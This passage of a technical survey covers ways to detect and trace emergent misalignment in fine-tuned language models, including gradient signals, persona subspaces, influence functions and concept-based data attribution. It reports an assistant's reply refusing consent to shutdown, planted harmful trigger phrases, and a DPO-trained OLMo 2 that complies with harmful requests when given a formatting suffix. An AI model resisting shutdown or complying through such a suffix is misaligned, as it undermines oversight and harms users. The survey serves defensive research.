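Nadaf looked for a signal at the first step of fine-tuning. The experiment used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and a set of questions unrelated to the training data, each with one misaligned and one aligned answer. The margin M is the average log-probability of the misaligned answers minus that of the aligned ones. M rises when the model shifts towards misaligned answers, even if the model still never produces one.

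In its first step, the optimiser Adam moves every parameter by the same amount in whichever direction lowers the loss L, so the step's direction is u = −sign(∇L). To first order, the effect on the margin is proportional to

R = ∇M · u.

Suppose the model had two parameters and ∇M = (−0.5, 0.1). If the loss gradient on insecure code is (3, −0.2), then u = (−1, 1) and R = 0.6. If the gradient on the educational version of the same code is (2, 0.1), then u = (−1, −1) and R = 0.4. Both steps move the model towards misaligned answers, but the step on insecure code has a larger effect.

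Nadaf found this pattern in the real model. The insecure step had the larger effect on 69% of 75 questions, though the difference was only about 7% of the effect the two steps shared. The reported effect size corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.54, barely better than chance.

The first-step reading also predicted how much the margin would move on each question over the next 375 steps, with a correlation of 0.77 to 0.80. This correlation is across questions within a run, so the reading helps identify the questions on which the margin will move most but gives little warning of whether the run will end in misalignment. The margin also rose on average when models were trained on the educational code, and judging answers after training did not show that the insecure-code models were worse.

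Cosine similarity with ∇M, which removes differences in scale, was 0.0233 for a first step on ordinary benign conversation and 0.0192 for one on insecure code. It was highest, at 0.0316, for insecure code with its prompts and answers scrambled. Any threshold low enough to flag the insecure code would also flag the benign conversation. The measure can only pick out bad intent when the developer has a matched benign version of the same data for comparison, and a developer who could write one would usually already know what was wrong.

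Predicting which questions a fine-tuned model will answer badly is useful for testing. Li and colleagues measured how far 822 user prompts lay from the average training prompt in the original model's activations. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Zhang and colleagues used activations recorded before fine-tuning to predict 20 to 50% of the variation in alignment scores between questions. A developer could use either method to choose test questions on which the model is likely to fail first. This would make behavioural tests more sensitive, so they would detect misalignment sooner and reduce any lead that internal signals have over them.

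### Removing the persona subspace during training

Nadaf also tested whether a particular set of directions is needed for misalignment to develop. To find these directions, Nadaf gave the model the same answer twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. Because the answer was identical, the difference in activations reflected the description of the speaker. Repeating this for many answers gave a few main directions in each of four domains, including code, and the directions from different domains overlapped far more than random directions would. Together they form what Nadaf calls a persona subspace, which exists before any harmful fine-tuning.

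If the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors spanning this subspace, projecting it out means replacing each activation h with

h − UUᵀh.

Nadaf projected the persona subspace out of the model's activations at three layers in every forward pass during fine-tuning. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, while projecting out a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. Adding the persona subspace to the original model's activations produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers without any fine-tuning.

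The projection also eliminated the narrow behaviour the model was being trained on, whose score fell from 0.902 to 0.000. Part of this drop results from how the behaviour is measured. The score comes from the same alignment ratings as the main result, so a model that becomes better aligned must score worse at giving bad advice. Losing the bad advice would be welcome in the medical assistant, but the projection may also remove the ability to represent a bad character at all, which a model needs to write a villain or explain a fraud. Nadaf did not test general abilities after the projection and could not rule this out. A benign fine-tune kept its full score under the same projection, but that score has the same measurement problem.

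A developer who waits for misaligned behaviour to appear loses most of this intervention's benefit, because projecting the subspace out of an already misaligned model removed only 36% of the misalignment. The subspace is present in every copy of the original model, so its presence does not warn of misalignment. A monitor would have to measure movement along it during training, which Nadaf did not track from checkpoint to checkpoint.

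### Doubts about robustness

Rao and colleagues question how stable emergent misalignment is. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad again. At first, about 40 good examples seemed to realign the model, and the second round of bad advice no longer misaligned it. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, bad advice could misalign the model again, so the apparent resistance came from this superficial difference.

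The sudden turn in the LoRA weights, seen only in the first phase, also did not mark the onset of misaligned behaviour. The turn was measured at each step by the cosine between the vectors from the current weights to the weights five steps earlier and five steps later. A straight path gives −1 and a complete reversal gives +1. The cosine spiked near step 200, but the misalignment rate did not change at that point.

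Nadaf replies that the length difference was in the good answers Rao and colleagues generated themselves, so it does not affect the datasets used in earlier work. This seems right. Rao and colleagues did reproduce the initial misalignment, and their results mainly undermine claims about rapid recovery and about the turn in the weights. But the length difference still matters for calibrating a monitor, because a detector trained on long good answers and short bad ones may learn to detect length. Parekh's SAE filter, which discards features of writing style, is one way to reduce this risk.

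### What kind of warning is available

None of these experiments shows an internal signal that reliably appears early enough before misaligned behaviour to be useful and has a known false positive rate. To test whether the toxic persona feature does this, researchers would need to record it at every checkpoint of both harmful and benign training runs, and compare it with behavioural tests large enough to detect rare failures. Safety degradation from training on harmless-looking data may be easier to predict, if internal drift builds up before refusal rates fall sharply.

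For now, the feature is better suited to checking a dataset than to deciding when to intervene in training. A developer could fine-tune one trial copy of the medical assistant on the dataset and another on data known to be clean. If the feature is more active in the first copy, the developer could inspect the dataset, even if both copies pass the behavioural tests. During the main run, returning to an earlier checkpoint may lose little of what the model has learned about the task when the training data is insecure code, but when it is bad medical advice, the last aligned checkpoint may have learned less than half of the task.

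## Influence functions and gradient tracing

Influence functions and gradient tracing use gradients to estimate how much each of the medical assistant's 10,000 answers contributed to its behaviour, without retraining the assistant for each one. Statisticians have used influence functions since the 1970s to find the data points that most affect a fitted model, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought them to deep learning. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, a form of gradient tracing that needs no second derivatives. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) scaled influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters, from a previous maximum of 300 million.

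### Deriving the influence function

To calculate the effect of giving one example slightly more or less weight, let J(θ) be the average loss over N training examples, with its minimum at θ*. Adding weight ε to example z moves the minimum to

θ(ε) = the θ that minimises J(θ) + εL(z, θ).

Setting ε to 1/N is the same as adding a second copy of z, and setting it to −1/N removes z. Finding θ(ε) exactly would require retraining, but we can derive its rate of change at ε = 0 in three steps.

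1. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so ∇J(θ(ε)) + ε∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0 for every small ε.
2. Differentiating with respect to ε and setting ε = 0 gives H(dθ/dε) + ∇L(z, θ*) = 0. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of J, which describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction.
3. Solving for the rate of change gives dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ*).

By the chain rule, a target f changes at the rate ∇f · dθ/dε. If f is the log-probability of a harmful answer h, then f = −L(h, θ), the two minus signs cancel, and

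influence of z on h = ∇L(h)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

A positive value means that more weight on z makes the harmful answer more likely. Removing z should change the answer's log-probability by about −1/N times this value.

A model with one parameter illustrates how accurate the approximation is. Suppose the model always outputs θ, its loss on a training number z is ½(θ − z)², and the training numbers are 1, 2, 3 and 10. The best θ is their mean, 4, and H is 1. The gradient on the number 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, so dθ/dε = 6. The estimated effect of removing that number (ε = −1/4) is therefore to change θ by −1.5, to 2.5. The correct value is 2, the mean of the other three numbers. The estimate is off because removing a quarter of the data is a large change. With 10,000 numbers, the predicted change would be within 0.01% of the true one.

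Koh and Liang showed that the formula can trace a model's errors to training examples when its assumptions hold. They trained a logistic regression on 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital. Before training, they removed 20 of the 24 children from the data, leaving four, three of whom had been readmitted. The model then misclassified many children. The cause was not clear from its coefficients, since 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the one for being a child. But when they computed influence on one misclassified child, the four children in the training data were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

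### What goes wrong in neural networks

Logistic regression with a suitable penalty has a single minimum, and ordinary software can find it. Language models break every assumption in the derivation.

| Assumption | Where the derivation needs it | What happens in a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Training has reached a minimum | Step 1 sets the gradient to zero | Developers stop early, often after one pass through the data |
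| The loss curves upwards in every direction | Step 3 inverts H | Many parameter settings fit equally well, so H has directions with zero or negative curvature |
| The change in weight is small | A rate at ε = 0 stands in for a finite change | Removing one answer in 10,000 is a small change, but removing 2,000 together is not |
| H is small enough to invert | Step 3 again | For 7 billion parameters, H has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries |

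Researchers usually handle the second problem by replacing H with G + λI, as *Steering by Influence* (2026) explains. G is the Gauss–Newton matrix, which is computed as if the model's outputs were a linear function of its parameters. It includes only the curvature of the loss with respect to those outputs, which is never negative for the loss that language models use. The damping term λI adds a small positive curvature in every direction, so the matrix always has an inverse.

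These repairs change what the formula estimates. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, showed that the repaired formula approximates the solution to another problem. With θˢ as the parameters at the end of training, finished or not, the problem is to minimise

average D(θ, θˢ) + εL(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²,

where D measures how far the model's predictions on the training data have moved from those at θˢ. The solution as ε varies is the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It describes how the finished model would change if someone adjusted the weight of one example while holding its other predictions, and its parameters, close to where they were.

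Bae and colleagues compared influence scores with the effects of deleting one randomly chosen training image at a time, 20 times for each network. For a small network that classifies handwritten digits, the scores had a correlation of −0.55 with the effect of retraining from the original starting point, 0.22 with the effect of further training from the trained model, and 0.98 with the PBRF. For a larger image network, ResNet-20, the correlations were 0.09, 0.02 and 0.81. Koh and Liang had earlier found a correlation of 0.86 with retraining in a network that had not converged, but that network had only 2,616 parameters, and they retrained it by continuing from the trained model. They also tested the 100 most influential images, whose effects are easier to distinguish from noise.

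A developer asking which answers misaligned the medical assistant wants to know how the whole training run would have gone without them, but the PBRF describes only a small adjustment at the end. Grosse and colleagues expect influence functions to miss large reorganisations of a model's internals during training, which could include a sudden onset of misalignment. Bae and colleagues also found that the error from the linear approximation rises sharply as more examples are removed together, and a developer acting on the scores would normally remove a large group.

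### How EK-FAC makes the calculation affordable

Even the repaired matrix is far too large to store. Koh and Liang avoided storing it with LiSSA, an iterative method that can take thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient. Grosse and colleagues used eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (EK-FAC), which other researchers had developed for training neural networks.

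EK-FAC first treats each layer separately, ignoring curvature between weights in different layers. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, this still leaves a curvature block with about 280 trillion entries. At each token, the gradient for such a matrix is the product of two vectors, the activation entering the layer and the gradient at the layer's output. If the two vary independently, two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, with about 34 million entries in total, are enough to describe the block. One records how the input activations vary together, and the other does the same for the output gradients.

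K-FAC's two small matrices also define a set of perpendicular directions in the space of the layer's weights. K-FAC estimates the curvature along each direction by multiplying one eigenvalue from each matrix. EK-FAC keeps the directions but measures the curvature along each one as the average squared gradient in that direction. To multiply a gradient by the inverse, EK-FAC expresses the gradient in these directions, divides each component by the curvature in that direction plus λ, and converts the result back to the original coordinates.

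The developer does this once for the target gradient and then needs only one dot product per training example. In Grosse and colleagues' tests, EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA and much faster, but they measured accuracy against the PBRF rather than against retraining. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, 2025) reports a controlled classification experiment in which more accurate Hessian approximations consistently gave better influence scores, so improving the approximation is probably worth the effort in at least some settings.

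Grosse and colleagues used influence functions to investigate a reply in which an AI assistant said it did not consent to being shut down. In a 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential passage they found was a scene from a novel in which a crew prepares to leave behind a computer named Hal. In an 810-million-parameter model, the top passages merely shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing". They searched only part of the pretraining data. They also computed influence on pretrained models, although a fine-tuned assistant had written the reply, so the result gives little evidence about how fine-tuning contributed to it.

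### Gradient tracing

TracIn starts from the training run that took place instead of an imagined one with different data. Suppose a single training step uses only example z:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(z, θₜ).

For a small step, the loss on the harmful answer h changes by approximately its gradient times the movement of the parameters:

L(h, θₜ₊₁) ≈ L(h, θₜ) + ∇L(h, θₜ) · (θₜ₊₁ − θₜ).

Substituting the first line into the second gives

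L(h, θₜ) − L(h, θₜ₊₁) ≈ η∇L(h, θₜ) · ∇L(z, θₜ).

If the gradients of the loss on z and on h point in similar directions, training on z lowers the loss on h and makes the harmful answer more likely. Adding up the estimated change in loss over every step that used z gives z's total contribution. When a step uses a batch of b examples, each example's estimate is divided by b. In a test on a small digit classifier, Pruthi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between the estimated and actual changes in loss at each step.

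The sum needs the parameters at every step, so the developer must either compute it during training or replay the run. The practical version uses K saved checkpoints:

TracIn(z, h) = Σₖ ηₖ ∇L(z, θₖ) · ∇L(h, θₖ).

This version assumes that training visits each example once between consecutive checkpoints. The medical assistant sees each answer only once in the whole run, so the assumption fails when there are several checkpoints. Pruthi and colleagues also interpret the score as an estimate of what z would have contributed if training had visited it at each checkpoint, and that interpretation still applies. The choice of checkpoints also matters. In their digit classifier, one checkpoint from the middle of training matched the full calculation better than the last checkpoint did, because gradients become very small once the loss levels off.

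The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent, which *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls unrealistic in practice. For Adam, the developer should replace η∇L(z) with the step the optimiser takes. Nadaf's forecast from the first optimiser step is this kind of calculation, with the misaligned-answer margin as the target.

TracIn and influence functions can score duplicates differently. If the medical assistant's data contains the same wrong paracetamol dose 50 times, removing one copy changes almost nothing, so its leave-one-out influence is close to zero. TracIn scores each copy by its contribution to the training steps that used it, which is more useful for finding a group of bad answers to remove.

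An example the model finds surprising has a large gradient, and the dot product can rank it highly for many unrelated targets. Pruthi and colleagues removed misclassified examples from some of their lists for this reason, and *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) also describes how such outliers receive inflated scores. A common remedy is to use the cosine,

cos(z, h) = ∇L(z) · ∇L(h) / (‖∇L(z)‖ ‖∇L(h)‖),

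which depends only on the directions of the two gradients.

### One example under three rules

Suppose the medical assistant had two parameters. The gradient of the loss on a harmful answer is (1, 0.5), and two training answers, A and B, have gradients (2, 0) and (0.5, 3). The average training loss has curvature 1 along the first parameter and 10 along the second, so H = diag(1, 10).

| Rule | Score of A | Score of B |
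|---|---|---|
| Dot product (TracIn at one checkpoint, η = 1) | 1 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 2 | 1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2 |
| Influence function | 2/1 + 0/10 = 2 | 0.5/1 + 1.5/10 = 0.65 |
| Cosine | 2/(1.118 × 2) ≈ 0.89 | 2/(1.118 × 3.041) ≈ 0.59 |

The dot product ranks them equally because a single training step on either would lower the loss on the harmful answer by the same amount. Three-quarters of B's score comes from the second parameter, along which the average loss curves steeply. Moving that parameter far would make the model worse on the rest of the training data, and training on that data would push the parameter back. The influence function therefore divides that part of B's score by 10.

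The cosine also lowers B's score, but because B's gradient, though long, lies mostly along the second parameter, while the target gradient points mainly along the first. The cosine does not depend on curvature, so if the curvatures were swapped, giving H = diag(10, 1), the influence function would score B higher than A, 1.55 to 0.2, while the cosine would still score A higher.

Ignoring gradient size can also make an example look more influential than it is. If the model had already learned A almost perfectly, A's gradient might shrink to (0.02, 0). Training on A again would then have almost no effect, and its dot product would fall to 0.02, but its cosine would remain 0.89.

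Damping can also nearly erase the difference between the first two rules, because a large λ reduces the influence function to roughly a dot product divided by a constant. With λ = 1,000, the two curvatures become 1,001 and 1,010, and B's influence score rises to 99% of A's.

### The 2024 critique

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions mostly perform poorly on these models. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B with LoRA and compared three gradient methods: LiSSA, DataInf (a fast approximation designed for LoRA) and the plain dot product of gradients. They also tried a simpler method that ranks training examples by how similar their activations are to the target's.

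The experiment closest to the medical assistant's case used benign data with 20 harmful examples mixed in, and tested which examples were responsible for a harmful answer. The results for Llama follow.

| Method | Top example is harmful (50% of data harmful) | Top example is harmful (8% of data harmful) | Harmful examples found in the top 20 (8% of data harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 95.0% | 0.1% | 13.4% |
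| LiSSA | 95.0% | 0.3% | 14.3% |
| DataInf | 92.5% | 7.3% | 13.6% |
| Activation similarity | 97.5% | 97.7% | 51.3% |

In the more diluted mixture, choosing the top example at random would yield a harmful one 8% of the time, so none of the gradient methods beat chance on that measure. Activation similarity did far better, although on Mistral it placed only 16.1% of the harmful examples in its top 20.

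The other two experiments gave similar results. Gradient methods could match arithmetic problems to training problems of the same type, but for sentence-editing tasks on Llama, their top example was of the right type only 14 to 39% of the time, compared with 100% for activation similarity. When the training data contained planted phrases that trigger harmful answers, gradient methods worked fairly well with one trigger and much worse with five.

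Li and colleagues give three reasons for these failures. First, they argue that under LoRA the Hessian has curvature in only a few directions, so with damping λ its inverse is close to a multiple of the identity matrix. Influence functions then reduce to the dot product, which would explain why LiSSA and the dot product scored almost the same. The argument holds in flat directions, but the inverse-Hessian correction still matters where curvature is large compared with λ. They also illustrated the argument with simulated matrices, not the Hessians of the fine-tuned models.

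Their second reason is that nobody can say when fine-tuning has converged, and the accuracy of the gradient methods fluctuated from checkpoint to checkpoint. The third is that the size of a parameter change does not predict the change in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama on benign data and on harmful data moved its parameters the same distance (0.13), but harmful answers rose by 0.24 percentage points with the benign data and 90.7 with the harmful data. This is a good argument against using the size of a parameter change to measure influence, but a weaker one against the influence formula, which multiplies the change by the gradient of a chosen target and so accounts for its direction.

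### Checking the scores by retraining

Li and colleagues mostly judged the methods by whether they picked examples with the expected label. This is reasonable in the harmful-data experiment, because training on the benign examples alone left the attack success rate at 0.48%, compared with 90.48% for the mixture. Sharing a category is otherwise weaker evidence that one example influenced another. They also retrained models on the data each method selected, and the data chosen by activation similarity worked better for emotion labelling and sentence editing. They did not test EK-FAC.

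Later studies rely more on retraining. One common measure is the linear datamodeling score, which *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) describes for GPT-2. Researchers train 100 models, each on a different half of the data, and predict each model's loss on a target by adding up the influence scores of the examples in its half. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the predicted and measured losses. It tests whether influence scores predict the effect of changing many examples together, so giving a high influence score to an example that shares keywords with the target but has no effect on training does not improve the result.

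In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), Dai and colleagues trained 270 small language models on data with different groups of sentences removed. Removing the sentences ranked highest by influence functions reduced the models' grasp of a grammatical rule more than removing the same number at random, even though none of the top-ranked sentences was a direct instance of the rule. The researchers caution that the scores may not predict the size of the effect and may miss redundant sentences that matter only as a group.

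In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) used retraining to establish which sentences a model had learned something from, then tested whether influence scores could find them. They trained one model on a full corpus and another without any sentence containing a given grammatical pattern or fact, and kept only the test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong. At best, 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences contained the pattern for phrases such as "there are few", but only 30% did for reflexives such as "himself", which a keyword search found every time. For facts, at most 35% of the ten top-ranked sentences contained the fact.

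Many of the other top-ranked sentences were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". Others reflected a flaw in the scoring. Sindlinger and colleagues scaled every gradient to the same length, as cosine similarity does, and 22% of the top sentences for facts learned from Wikipedia were fragments such as a place name and a date. One mention of the right name accounts for much of the gradient in such a short text.

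In Sindlinger and colleagues' experiments, K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns and plain gradient similarity did worst. Paulo and colleagues, whose filtered datasets did change how misaligned a model became, found that EK-FAC had only a small advantage over gradient cosine similarity at the last checkpoint. The difference may come from LoRA, because Sindlinger and colleagues trained whole models from scratch, while Paulo and colleagues trained only adapters. Li and colleagues' first argument implies that the curvature correction should matter less for adapters.

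Paulo and colleagues also provide the most direct evidence against judging attribution methods by how well they match labels. In an even mixture of good and bad advice, the safety classifier WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly (AUROC 0.9998), while EK-FAC did less well (0.917). Yet filtering by EK-FAC scores changed the misalignment rate at least as much as filtering by WildGuard. A method that is worse at recognising bad examples can therefore be no worse at finding the examples that affect misalignment. This counters the general claim that influence functions fail on language models, but it doesn't address the result at 8% harmful data, which is close to the medical assistant's 10%. None of these retraining studies used a mixture with a similarly low share of harmful data.

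The choice of target may explain part of the trouble in that experiment. Li and colleagues traced a harmful answer that listed numbered steps for insider trading, and DataInf's top match was a numbered list of ways to recycle paper. The gradient of a whole answer reflects its format, grammar and topic as well as the model's tendency to give such answers. Sindlinger and colleagues reduced this problem by computing influence on two nearly identical sentences, one correct and one incorrect, and taking the difference. For reflexives, the correct sentence alone was not enough to find the relevant data. A developer could do the same with a harmful and a harmless answer to one question, written in the same format, so that most of what the answers share cancels out.

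## Attributing a change in a concept to individual examples

Comparing a harmful and a harmless answer to the same question cancels much of what they share, but the result still concerns one question on one topic. A developer whose probe shows the medical assistant shifting towards harm needs to know which training answers caused the shift, whatever their wording. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) studied which training examples matter when a network learns a concept in a hidden layer. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, addressed this question for language models by using a concept direction as the target of an influence function.

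### Why a single answer is a poor target

Every token of an answer contributes to its gradient, including tokens unrelated to harm. In one example, Kowal and colleagues asked a model fine-tuned on misaligned opinions how to get revenge. It recommended attacking the person with a weapon, and also mentioned identity verification, privacy and speech laws. They traced this answer with an ordinary influence function and grouped the training data by the SAE features active on each example. The most influential groups concerned legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences. When they used an "evil" direction as the target instead, the top groups concerned historical oppression, conspiracy theories and criminality, and their influence came mostly from the misaligned half of the data.

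Averaging the gradients of several harmful answers only partly solves this. It reduces the effect of topics that appear in one answer, but keeps whatever all the answers have in common, such as being fluent advice in English. To remove the common part, Paulo and colleagues sample ten answers to each test question, have a judge model score each one for alignment, and weight each answer's gradient by its score minus the question's average. Suppose three answers score 1, 7 and 7. The average is 5, so their gradients get weights of −4, 2 and 2. These weights add up to zero, so anything the three gradients share cancels, leaving the difference between the misaligned answer and the aligned ones.

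This works only if the model already gives answers that differ in alignment and a judge can tell them apart. By contrast, we can read a concept direction from the activations on any input, even when every answer still passes the behavioural tests.

### The concept as the target

Let a(x) be the activation at a chosen layer for a test input x, and let v be the concept direction. The new target is the projection of one onto the other:

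f(x) = v · a(x).

Putting this target into the influence function gives

influence of z on the concept = −∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

A positive value means that training on z increases the concept's activation on x. (Kowal and colleagues leave out the minus sign, which only reverses the ranking.) The rest of the calculation, including the EK-FAC approximation of the curvature, is the same as for an ordinary influence function, so the method takes nearly the same amount of compute.

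The projection that Nghiem and colleagues' monitor tracks is a target of this kind. If x ranges over their 115 neutral prompts and v is the harmlessness direction, the average of f(x) equals the monitor's reading, and the formula estimates how much each training answer contributed to it. Kowal and colleagues instead used the fine-tuned model's own answers as test inputs, choosing those a judge had rated most evil, and measured success by the behaviour of retrained models. Their experiments therefore tested whether the method finds data that causes bad behaviour, but not whether it can explain a small drift that has not yet affected behaviour.

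The target also depends only on the parameters up to the chosen layer, because later layers cannot affect that layer's activations. If an example makes the model more harmful mainly by changing later layers, Concept Influence will underestimate its effect.

### Two cheaper approximations

Kowal and colleagues show how Concept Influence relates to two simpler scores that can be computed without gradients. Their argument has four steps, each of which discards something.

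1. Replace H with the identity matrix. The score becomes −∇f(x) · ∇L(z), which is gradient tracing at a single checkpoint with the concept as the target. It no longer takes account of curvature.

2. Ignore how training on one input affects another. By the chain rule, ∇f(x) = J(x)ᵀv, where J(x) contains the derivatives of the activation with respect to each parameter. Similarly, the relevant part of ∇L(z) is J(z)ᵀg, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation on z. The score is therefore −vᵀJ(x)J(z)ᵀg. The product J(x)J(z)ᵀ describes how an update that changes the activation on z also changes the activation on x. Replacing it with the identity matrix leaves −v · g, from which the test input has disappeared.

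3. Replace the gradient with a difference between two answers. The vector −g is the direction in which the activation on z would have to move to lower the loss. Let q be the training prompt, y the training answer and y′ the answer the model would give by itself. Kowal and colleagues assume that −g points roughly from the activation on y′ to the activation on y, which gives the projection difference,

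   v · [a(q, y) − a(q, y′)].

They state this relation as approximate and do not prove it. The score no longer depends on the loss, so it does not reflect how improbable the training answer is under the model.

4. Leave out the model's own answer. This gives the vector filter, v · a(q, y), which measures how strongly the training answer expresses the concept but not whether the model would have expressed it anyway.

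Discarding the test input matters most for emergent misalignment. Training on bad medical advice can make a model worse only at medicine or worse in general, depending on how an update on one kind of prompt affects the model's responses to another. After the second step, the formula contains no information about that effect. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) also traces gradients through a model's representations, mainly to find deliberately planted examples.

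Kowal and colleagues timed the methods on 1,000 training examples.

| Method | Score | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Influence | −∇f(x)ᵀH⁻¹∇L(z) | 1,170 seconds |
| Projection difference | v · [a(q, y) − a(q, y′)] | 142 seconds |
| Vector filter | v · a(q, y) | 57 seconds |

An ordinary influence function took 1,161 seconds. At these speeds, the medical assistant's 10,000 answers would take about three and a quarter hours with Concept Influence, 24 minutes with projection difference and under 10 minutes with the vector filter. The times for the two gradient methods do not include estimating the curvature, so the real gap between them and the other two methods is wider. Projection difference is slower than the vector filter mainly because the model must generate its own answer to every training prompt. Both of these faster methods use only the original model, so a developer can run them before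 fine-tuning begins.

### When the approximations disagree

Suppose the medical assistant's data contains two examples, and each answer is scored by its projection onto an "evil" direction. In example A, a novelist asks for a poisoner's monologue. The training answer scores 3.0. The original model already writes a convincing poisoner, and its answer scores 2.9. In example B, a parent asks how much paracetamol to give a toddler. The training answer scores 1.5 because it sounds like ordinary advice, while the original model's careful answer scores −1.0.

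| Example | Training answer | Model's own answer | Vector filter | Projection difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| B | 1.5 | −1.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The vector filter ranks A first and projection difference ranks B first. Projection difference should predict change better, because fine-tuning changes a model only where the training answer differs from what the model would already do. The gradient on A may be large if the two monologues are worded differently, but little of it should point along the evil direction. A developer who relied on the vector filter would delete A, which is harmless fiction, and might keep B, which contains the dangerous dose.

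The two methods give the same ranking when the model's own answers all have about the same projection, since subtracting a constant doesn't change the order. This is most likely when the prompts are similar and the original model answers them all carefully. The rankings differ when some prompts require villains, insults or descriptions of crime.

Projection difference also has a weakness, because it compares the training answer with what the model would say before training. If other examples make the assistant more reluctant to write villains, its own answer to the novelist might fall from 2.9 to 1.0 halfway through training. Example A would then pull it back up by 2.0, and the score of 0.1 computed before training would be out of date.

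### Filtering four datasets

Kowal and colleagues tested the methods by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets, each with half sound and half bad answers. The bad answers were extreme political opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code, and wrong solutions to school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. In one wrong solution, "half as many" becomes twice as many. For each method, the researchers ranked the training examples, removed those at the top or bottom, retrained the model, and had a judge rate how evil its answers were.

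Concept Influence gave the best results for the evil trait in Qwen on all four datasets. The methods that need less compute also beat ordinary influence functions on the opinions and medical advice datasets, where the training material is similar to the questions used to test for evil. They did worse on less similar material. On the mathematics data, the vector filter sometimes failed entirely to identify the harmful examples, and projection difference was less reliable than the gradient methods. This is expected from the derivation. A wrong sum does not sound evil, so its projection gives little information, and an approximation without a test input has no other way to detect that training on wrong sums affects answers on other subjects.

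A small part of the data can account for much of the harm. Training Qwen on only the 10 to 20% of examples ranked highest often made it more evil than training it on the full mixture. For insecure code, the evil score was near 1% with the full dataset and about ten times as high with the selected examples. Part of that increase is unsurprising, because half of the full dataset was sound code and the selected examples presumably contained much less of it.

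Some of the sycophancy results support subtracting the model's own answer. Projection difference was the best method for Qwen on the opinions and medical advice datasets. Kowal and colleagues suggest that this is because Qwen was already somewhat sycophantic before training, so the difference between answers identified the examples that would make it more sycophantic. But the vector filter worked well for sycophancy in Llama on the same two datasets, so subtracting is not consistently better.

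The comparison also does not show why Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions. Researchers find a concept direction by subtracting activations on harmless answers from activations on evil ones, whereas the ordinary influence functions used only the model's most evil answers. The four methods compared did not include Paulo and colleagues' weighted target, which does subtract and might have reduced the difference in performance. Still, the choice of target clearly affects the ranking. In most cases, the two methods that need less compute, which use the same direction as Concept Influence, gave scores that correlated more strongly with those from Concept Influence than with those from ordinary influence functions.

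Kowal and colleagues then tried real data, the English part of OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. About 2 to 3% of it is toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all of it raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of examples that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score, with an evil score of 0.8. The method that needs the least compute thus did best on the most realistic data. However, the evil score rose with the amount of training data, so some of the improvement may come from training on less data, and all the differences in evil score are small on a scale of 0 to 100.

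No dataset in these experiments is quite like the medical assistant's. Half of the answers in the four constructed datasets were bad, compared with a tenth in the medical assistant's. OpenAssistant contains a few toxic conversations but no systematic bad advice.

### A harmful behaviour from ordinary preference data

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) studies a harmful behaviour that arose unintentionally when the research institute Ai2 trained its open model OLMo 2 with DPO. In most tests of attribution, researchers insert the bad data themselves. Ai2 published the model from before and after DPO, along with the 378,000 preference pairs it used, which let outsiders look for the cause.

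Before DPO, the 7-billion-parameter model refused requests such as "Write a message spreading false information about a competitor". After DPO, it still refused them unless they ended with a formatting instruction, such as "(no more than 50 words)". With that addition, it complied in 95 of 100 attempts. Xiao and Aranguri found the same pattern across 120 real user prompts that combined a harmful request with a formatting instruction, and a stronger effect in the 32-billion-parameter version.

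To trace the behaviour, they represent both the change in the model and each training pair as a difference between two answers. Let y_DPO and y_SFT be the answers that the models after and before DPO give to the same prompt x. They feed both answers through the model from before DPO, average the activations over tokens, and subtract. The average over 150 prompts is the behaviour vector:

b = average of [a(x, y_DPO) − a(x, y_SFT)].

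For a preference pair with prompt q, preferred answer y⁺ and rejected answer y⁻, the datapoint vector is

p = a(q, y⁺) − a(q, y⁻).

The pair's score is the cosine between b and p. A high score means that the preferred answer differs from the rejected one in the same way that the model's new answers differ from its old ones. To check b, the researchers added it to the pre-DPO model's activations. The model began to comply with harmful requests, but only when they included a formatting instruction, so b seems to capture this particular behaviour rather than harmfulness in general.

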